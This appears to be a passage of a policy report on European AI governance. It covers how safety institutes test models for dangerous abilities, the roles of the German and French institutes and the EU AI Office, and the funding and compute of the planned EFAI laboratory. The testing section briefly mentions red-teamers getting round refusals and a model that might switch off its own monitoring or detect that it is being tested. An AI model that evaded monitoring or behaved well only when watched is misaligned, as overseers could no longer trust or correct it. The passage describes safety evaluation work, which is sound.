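Institutes differ in their methods, but an evaluation of a model's dangerous abilities usually goes roughly like this:

1. The institute and the developer agree on what the testers can use, what they must keep secret and who will see the results.
2. Specialists choose a specific danger, such as whether the model could help an amateur break into a hospital's network. They build an isolated copy of such a network and divide the attack into tasks.
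3. Engineers give the model tools, such as a command line, and try different instructions. A careless set-up makes a model look weaker than it is.
4. They run each task many times and compare the results with those of people working without the model.
5. Other testers try to get round the safeguards that should make the model refuse.
6. The institute reports weaknesses to the developer, ideally before release, and briefs its government.

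A test with few runs can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds at an attack once in every 100 attempts, a tester who runs the task 20 times has only an 18 percent chance of seeing it succeed. With 300 runs, the chance rises to 95 percent.

Loss of control is harder to test. Engineers may give a model a chance to switch off its own monitoring and see whether it does. But if the model detects that it is being tested, they may learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do elsewhere.

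To do this work properly, testers need access to the model before its public release, with generous usage limits. They also need a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still contain the knowledge needed to carry out the attack. Access to the model's written reasoning and some details of its training also helps. All of this is commercially sensitive, and neither INESIA nor the German institute can force a developer to provide it.

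Access will be difficult to get. Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to take part when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, according to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*. Even a signed access agreement would presumably not have protected a German tester from the American order of 12 June, which cut off access to Mythos 5.

Germany's institute relies on the Bundesnetzagentur, which also helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Pralle and colleagues warned that developers might hesitate to share information with the institute if the agency could use it to ask the Commission to act against them. They suggested that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and keep individual developers' secrets to itself. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow while the institute depends on those agencies for its staff.

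OpenAI seems at least willing to talk. In its 2026 entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts*, the company supports founding the institute and offers its experience from abroad, but does not promise access to any model.

### Where the EU's AI Office begins

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If a developer does not cooperate, the Commission can demand documents and access to the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

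National authorities supervise most products and services that use AI. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) explained in July that existing German regulators remain responsible for their own fields, such as Bafin for finance. The Bundesnetzagentur coordinates them and supervises products that had no regulator before.

| Body | What it examines | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models on the EU market | Yes |
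| National authorities such as Bafin | AI products and services in their field | Yes, within that field |
| INESIA and the German institute | Risks to the country and methods of testing | No |

For example, a German bank might use an American model to decide who gets a loan. Bafin would supervise the bank's loan system, and the AI Office would check whether the American developer had met its duties. The German institute might test whether criminals could use the same model to break into the bank.

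These roles overlap most when testers find something serious. Germany has yet to decide what happens next, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. The institute can warn the developer and its own government, but only a body with legal powers could stop the model's sale. If German testers took every finding to the AI Office, developers would soon treat them as inspectors, but without any such reports the office might miss a danger that the testers knew about. The government needs to publish a rule for such cases before one arises.

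France may need a different rule, because helping with regulation is one of INESIA's official tasks. This could limit what the two institutes tell each other. If a developer gives the German institute confidential information on the understanding that no regulator will see it, the developer will want to know whether INESIA could pass it to regulators.

### What has come of the cooperation

By early August the German core team was exchanging information with its French and British counterparts and with the AI Office. France and Germany do not seem to have published a joint evaluation or a working agreement between the institutes since then. This modest result is not surprising, since the German institute has officially existed for only three months.

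The cooperation can build on existing ties between the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and the BSI. They have worked together for years and published joint recommendations on AI programming assistants in October 2024. They also already know how to handle each other's classified information. A joint cyber test of a widely available model would be a realistic next step, since it would not need the developer's permission.

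### Two national institutes or one European effort

Supporters of an EU solution can point out that a model is the same in Paris and Berlin, so testing it twice makes little sense. Few people can do this work, and governments compete for them with companies that pay far more. Developers may also lose patience if 27 institutes ask for the same access. Kevin Baum, who helped develop an early concept for a German institute, told CERTAIN that it was important not to simply build another centre and add to fragmentation. The AI Office also has the legal power to demand access, which both national institutes lack.

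The main argument for national institutes is security. EU law leaves national security to the member states, and the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market rather than the danger to a single country. If tests showed that a model could help someone attack the German power grid, the German government would want to compare the result with secret intelligence, which it might not share with 26 other governments. Pralle and colleagues add that until Germany has its own testers, it depends on what institutes abroad choose to tell it.

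Developers may also speak more openly to scientists than to an authority that can fine them. This argument is weaker in Germany as long as the Bundesnetzagentur supplies part of the team.

Working together would help the institutes with the cost of testing. If each ran the task described above 150 times, each would have a 78 percent chance of seeing the rare success. If they used the same set-up and shared their results, their combined chance would be 95 percent. They could also divide the subjects between them and keep a shared set of unpublished tests, which developers could not train their models to pass.

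The French and German institutes would have little to share if neither had early access to the important models. Britain's institute gets such access because it has money, computing power and a reputation for good work, though even its access is not guaranteed. Sharing expertise with France can improve Germany's methods, but Germany will still need to fund its own institute.

Legal supervision of AI models clearly belongs at EU level, where the AI Office already does it. Testing models for national security risks fits less well there because so much of it depends on secrets. France and Germany should share non-secret methods, test software and results with the AI Office and other member states, since smaller countries are unlikely to build their own institutes. The two cabinets have promised to contribute to European efforts, which allows for this, but they have not yet said what they will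 share.

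## The European frontier AI laboratory, July to December 2026

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a plan for a non-profit laboratory that would research new kinds of AI. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. It has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It is almost certainly the European Frontier AI initiative that France and Germany promised in July to take forward.

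### From the Berlin summit to Brühl

At the Berlin summit in November 2025, France and Germany said they wanted to make Europe a leader in frontier AI through cooperation between governments and companies, according to Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*. The European Commission joined them as the third founder.

The founders aimed to create the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world", according to *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They promised researchers competitive salaries, scientific freedom and good access to computing. Once a project was promising enough for private investors, the laboratory would hand it over to them.

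By January 2026 the plan had the support of 30 leading researchers and a launch date in late March, according to an internal document reported by Bertuzzi (2026) in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. On 6 February a second internal document gave more detail about the research. The early priorities included AI agents, reinforcement learning, AI for robots and other machines, and "world models", according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. The laboratory would work on ideas too far from a product for most companies, and its researchers could leave to found start-ups. About seven weeks before the planned launch, the founders had not settled its funding, location or leadership.

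In July 2026, France and Germany were still working out which organisations would run the laboratory. The Franco-German Ministerial Council promised to settle this "in the very short term" and expected a third state to join by the end of the summer.

### The launch in Paris

By December the initiative included seven states, more than the two cabinets had forecast, though it is unclear whether any of them joined before the end of summer. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment.

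The evidence that EFAI continues the July initiative is strong. France, Germany and the Commission back both, and both are non-profit partnerships between governments and private investors. EFAI's research agenda also includes world models, one of the priorities in the February document. The initials match too, since "European Frontier AI" shortens to EFAI. The new name may be more accurate, because "frontier" suggests a rival to the most capable models of the day, while the laboratory mainly aims to find out what could replace them.

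The launch came eight months after the original date and four and a half months after Brühl. That is longer than "very short term" suggests, but still fairly quick for a project with seven governments. EFAI still has to hire researchers and give them access to the chips before it is a working laboratory.

EFAI will be non-profit, but its legal form, leader and location are unclear. CFG recommended a director who understands both the technology and politics, and warned against a board that decides by consensus. With seven governments, the Commission and private partners involved, requiring unanimity would let any one of them block a decision to stop a failing project in its own country.

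### Who pays

Companies and other private partners have committed most of the announced money, €800 million over five years, and the public side provides computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The computing time amounts to 100 million GPU hours a year. A GPU hour is one hour of use of one GPU, the type of chip that most developers use to train AI models.

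That figure comes from Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated French news summary. The summary also implies that the seven countries are contributing more than €1 billion themselves, which does not fit the private commitments and is probably a mistake.

The public contribution could still be worth more than the private one. If a suitable chip rents for a plausible €2 an hour, 100 million hours a year would cost €200 million, or €1 billion over five years. Together with the private money, this would give EFAI resources worth €1.8 billion. "More than €1 billion" seems low for that total, so the founders may have counted only the first year of computing, or valued the chips at what they cost the state to run.

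France and Germany do not seem to have published their shares. These may be hard to work out even later, because a government that lends time on a supercomputer it has already bought needs no new budget line. This makes the contribution easier to promise, but other scientists will lose that computing time unless the governments buy more chips.

The private figure also needs caution. Open Future (2026), a European think tank on digital policy, found that announcements about AI funding often mix money already spent with future commitments and political pledges. When OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, its backers announced $1 billion, but by its own account it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a profit-making company because it could not raise enough for computing any other way.

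EFAI's private partners will presumably want something in return for their €800 million. They cannot receive dividends from a non-profit, but they could get shares in its start-ups, early access to results or a say in what it studies. Each of these could conflict with the plan for an open laboratory.

Eight large European companies pledged in Paris that week to work together on AI projects. The pledge is not part of EFAI's funding. President Emmanuel Macron announced it with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, and said "we are clearly convinced that we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

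### What 100 million GPU hours can do

A year has 8,760 hours, so EFAI's allowance of 100 million chip-hours equals about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year. Chips sometimes break down or sit idle between jobs. If they were busy 80 percent of the time, EFAI would need about 14,300.

This is a lot of computing power for a research institute. JUPITER, the supercomputer at Jülich in western Germany, has about 24,000 chips, which scientists from many fields share. Meta used about 31 million GPU hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which was among the best open models when it was released in July 2024. EFAI could repeat that training run three times a year, and newer chips would do more work per hour.

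EFAI's 11,400 chips provide very little computing capacity compared with what a leading AI company has. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal with Google for up to one million AI chips, which was to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Google's chips differ from GPUs, so it is fairer to compare electricity use than chip counts. If 100,000 chips with their cooling draw 150 megawatts, EFAI's would draw 17 megawatts. The Google deal alone would therefore give Anthropic about 60 times as much capacity, though Anthropic needs much of it to serve customers.

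The gap in spending is also large. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion (€4.4 billion at this summer's exchange rate) on computing for research and training in 2024. EFAI would have about €360 million a year, counting private money and computing time valued at €2 an hour. That is about a twelfth of OpenAI's 2024 figure for computing alone, and the leading companies have grown enormously since.

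The planned AI gigafactories could narrow the gap. Each would have nearly nine times EFAI's chip allowance, and the seven together would more than double the EU's current computing power, as McNeil reported. But governments had firmly committed only about €1 billion when the Commission opened the bidding in July (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), so EFAI can't count on the gigafactories in its first years.

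### What the researchers would look for

An AI model's architecture is the basic design that determines how it turns an input into an output. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer reads text in small pieces, works out how strongly each piece relates to the others, and predicts the next piece. Developers have greatly improved transformers by making them larger and training them on more data.

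EFAI is to study different architectures, including models of the physical world. A world model predicts what will happen next in a place, usually from video or sensor data, and a robot might use one like this:

1. The model turns the camera image into a compact description, such as a cup near the edge of a table.
2. It predicts how the scene would change after each possible movement. Pushing the cup from the left would make it fall, for example.
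3. The robot's software compares these predictions with the goal, which is to clear the table without breaking anything.
4. The robot makes the best movement, and the camera shows whether the prediction was right.

A robot with a good world model can simulate its actions and find mistakes before making them in a factory. This could be useful to Europe's many machine builders.

The February priorities also included reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. American and Chinese companies already use it heavily, so EFAI's researchers would need a new version of the method to stand out.

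To test a new architecture, researchers usually train small models of the old and new designs on the same data. If the new design does better, they repeat the comparison with larger models to see whether the advantage lasts. EFAI could run 1,000 small tests a year at 10,000 GPU hours each and 20 medium ones at a million hours each. These would use 30 million hours and leave 70 million for one or two large models.

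The larger tests are essential because an advantage in small models can disappear in larger ones. Suppose a new design needs a tenth as much data as a transformer at the smallest size, and this tenfold advantage halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. It falls to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and at the next step the transformer is ahead. A laboratory that could afford only the first two tests would announce a breakthrough, even though the full set would have led it to drop the idea.

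### How EFAI differs from two competitions

Two other public programmes have similar names and aims. SPRIND runs Next Frontier AI, a staged contest, and the European Commission runs the Frontier AI Grand Challenge with EuroHPC.

| | EFAI | Next Frontier AI | Frontier AI Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Seven states, the Commission and private partners | SPRIND | European Commission and EuroHPC |
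| Intended result | One non-profit laboratory | Up to three companies | One open-source model |
| Support | 100 million GPU hours a year and €800 million in private commitments | Up to €125 million in grants | Up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year |
| Stage | Starts in spring 2027 | Ten teams at work since July 2026 | Winner chosen in June 2026 |

SPRIND announced its contest in December 2025 as the start of a five-to-seven-year programme. It said in *Leapfrogging our way to European sovereignty in AI* (2025) that it wanted to build at least three European laboratories that would lead in whatever comes next, rather than enter the current race in language models. Unlike EFAI, these laboratories would be companies with products to sell.

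The agency named the ten teams on 17 July 2026, the day of the Brühl meeting. Three are German, two French, two British, two Swiss and one Italian. To qualify, each had to propose an approach that could be at least ten times better than current AI on one important measure, such as the amount of data or energy it needs (SPRIND, 2026). Some teams are building world models for robots, and others aim to build AI that keeps learning while people use it. One is training a model on the internal numbers of other AI models instead of on text or images.

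The winners are to emerge in autumn 2028, and SPRIND will then help each raise €1 billion from public and private investors. Four of the ten teams come from outside the EU. Including them is sensible if the aim is to find the best ideas, but awkward if governments later restrict support to EU-controlled companies, as the Commission has proposed for quantum technology.

The Commission's competition had a more conventional goal. According to the European Commission, it called for general-purpose models with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). That is about the size of Meta's 2024 model. Applicants had until 13 April 2026, and EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner computing time on one or more of its supercomputers.

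On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The project is not meant to discover a new architecture, but the model could be useful to public administrations quite soon, particularly in smaller languages such as Maltese or Latvian, which American companies have less reason to prioritise.

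The three programmes can complement one another. EFAI could find a promising architecture, a company of the kind SPRIND supports could turn it into a product, and administrations could use EUROPA's model in the meantime. They will also compete for the same few hundred experienced researchers. A researcher may well prefer a company in which she owns shares to a public laboratory, unless EFAI offers her more computing power or more freedom.

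### The case for a new architecture

Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's challenges, argues that a laboratory that copies what the leaders did five years ago will end up five years behind. A newcomer has a better chance with the next generation of AI, because nobody has yet settled what it will look like. Catching up by building transformers would require buying as many chips as the American companies, and would work only if those companies stopped advancing.

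The history of the transformer gives this argument some support. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced it, trained its larger model for three and a half days on eight chips, or 672 GPU hours. EFAI's 11,400 chips could supply those hours in less than four minutes. The chips of 2017 were much slower, but the example shows that an important idea can start without a huge computer.

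A non-profit also has more freedom to pursue ideas that may fail. CFG pointed out that leading companies are under pressure to release new models quickly, which discourages long experiments. EFAI's researchers could spend two years making models more reliable or easier to understand, even if this did not improve the next product.

European start-ups are already pursuing similar research with private money, which somewhat weakens the case for a public laboratory. AMI Labs in Paris, which also works on world models, raised more than $1 billion in its first large funding round, about as much as EFAI's announced total. EFAI therefore has to offer something AMI does not. Open publication is the best candidate, because universities and smaller companies could build on EFAI's results without buying a licence.

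### Whether it is too small or too late

EFAI has too little money to compete for the most capable general-purpose model. According to CFG, the cost of developing frontier models grows about 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, the eight-month launch delay more than doubled the cost. A model that cost €300 million when EFAI opened would cost over €1 billion a year later, while EFAI's budget would stay the same. That is more than all the private commitments combined.

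SPRIND faces the same objection over a much smaller sum. Costard answers that its €125 million is meant to bring the technology to the point where investors will put in billions, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). That is a reasonable answer for a contest meant to produce companies. It works less well for EFAI because, even if its start-ups could raise capital, its own laboratory would still depend on seven governments and a group of donors.

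EFAI does not need to build the largest model. Its budget is large enough to test many architectures and train a few at a substantial size. If one of them works, someone else will have to pay for training it at the largest scale, and it would help to know beforehand who that will be.

The objection about timing depends on how long transformers keep improving. If they soon reach a limit, EFAI could start in 2027 without much of a disadvantage. But they are still improving quickly, and the American companies are also looking for new architectures, with many more chips. The EU envoy's deadline of 12 to 18 months, reported by Euronews, would leave EFAI between 5 and 14 months from its first day, hardly enough to recruit a team and complete one round of tests.

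The project still has a purpose, because Europe will need people who know how to train advanced models whether or not it catches up by 2028, and they learn this mainly by doing it. Costard told Euronews (2026) that Europe has the research pedigree but needs faster, less cumbersome public funding to keep its best researchers. EFAI's first year will test whether seven governments can provide it. A researcher who has to wait four months for computing time will probably go to a company that can offer it the same week.

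### Who would benefit from a discovery

Publishing its research openly could also help EFAI's competitors. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to build the models behind ChatGPT. If EFAI publishes a better architecture, the companies with 60 times its computing power could be the first to train a large model with it. European taxpayers, having paid for the research, might then buy the resulting product from a Californian company.

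Supporters can reply that a published paper rarely includes everything its researchers learned, such as which settings failed and which data helped. If those researchers start a company in Paris or Munich, this knowledge can give it a lead of several months, though it would still need European capital to use that lead. SPRIND's Johannes Otterbach is somewhat encouraged by the recent billion-dollar funding rounds, but thinks Europe needs about thirty such companies rather than three, with European investors holding the majority.

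On the day of the Berlin summit, Anke Hassel and Frieder Kitsch raised a broader objection in *European Tech Sovereignty Requires Digital Leverage, Not Self-Sufficiency* (2025). They argued that sovereignty depends on control, but the governments were treating it as a matter of how much Europe can build. This criticism partly applies to EFAI, because it will probably run on American chips. EFAI also would not have helped a ministry that lost access to Anthropic's models in June, since a research laboratory offers no replacement service.

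The founders could address control when they write EFAI's statutes. EFAI could publish basic research at once but give companies based in the participating states a year's head start on selected results, in return for a fee that pays for more computing. The founders will need an exception to openness anyway, because some of the work could help people carry out cyberattacks, and CFG expects foreign intelligence services to try to steal the most valuable results. Each exception would make EFAI a little less attractive to scientists drawn by its openness.
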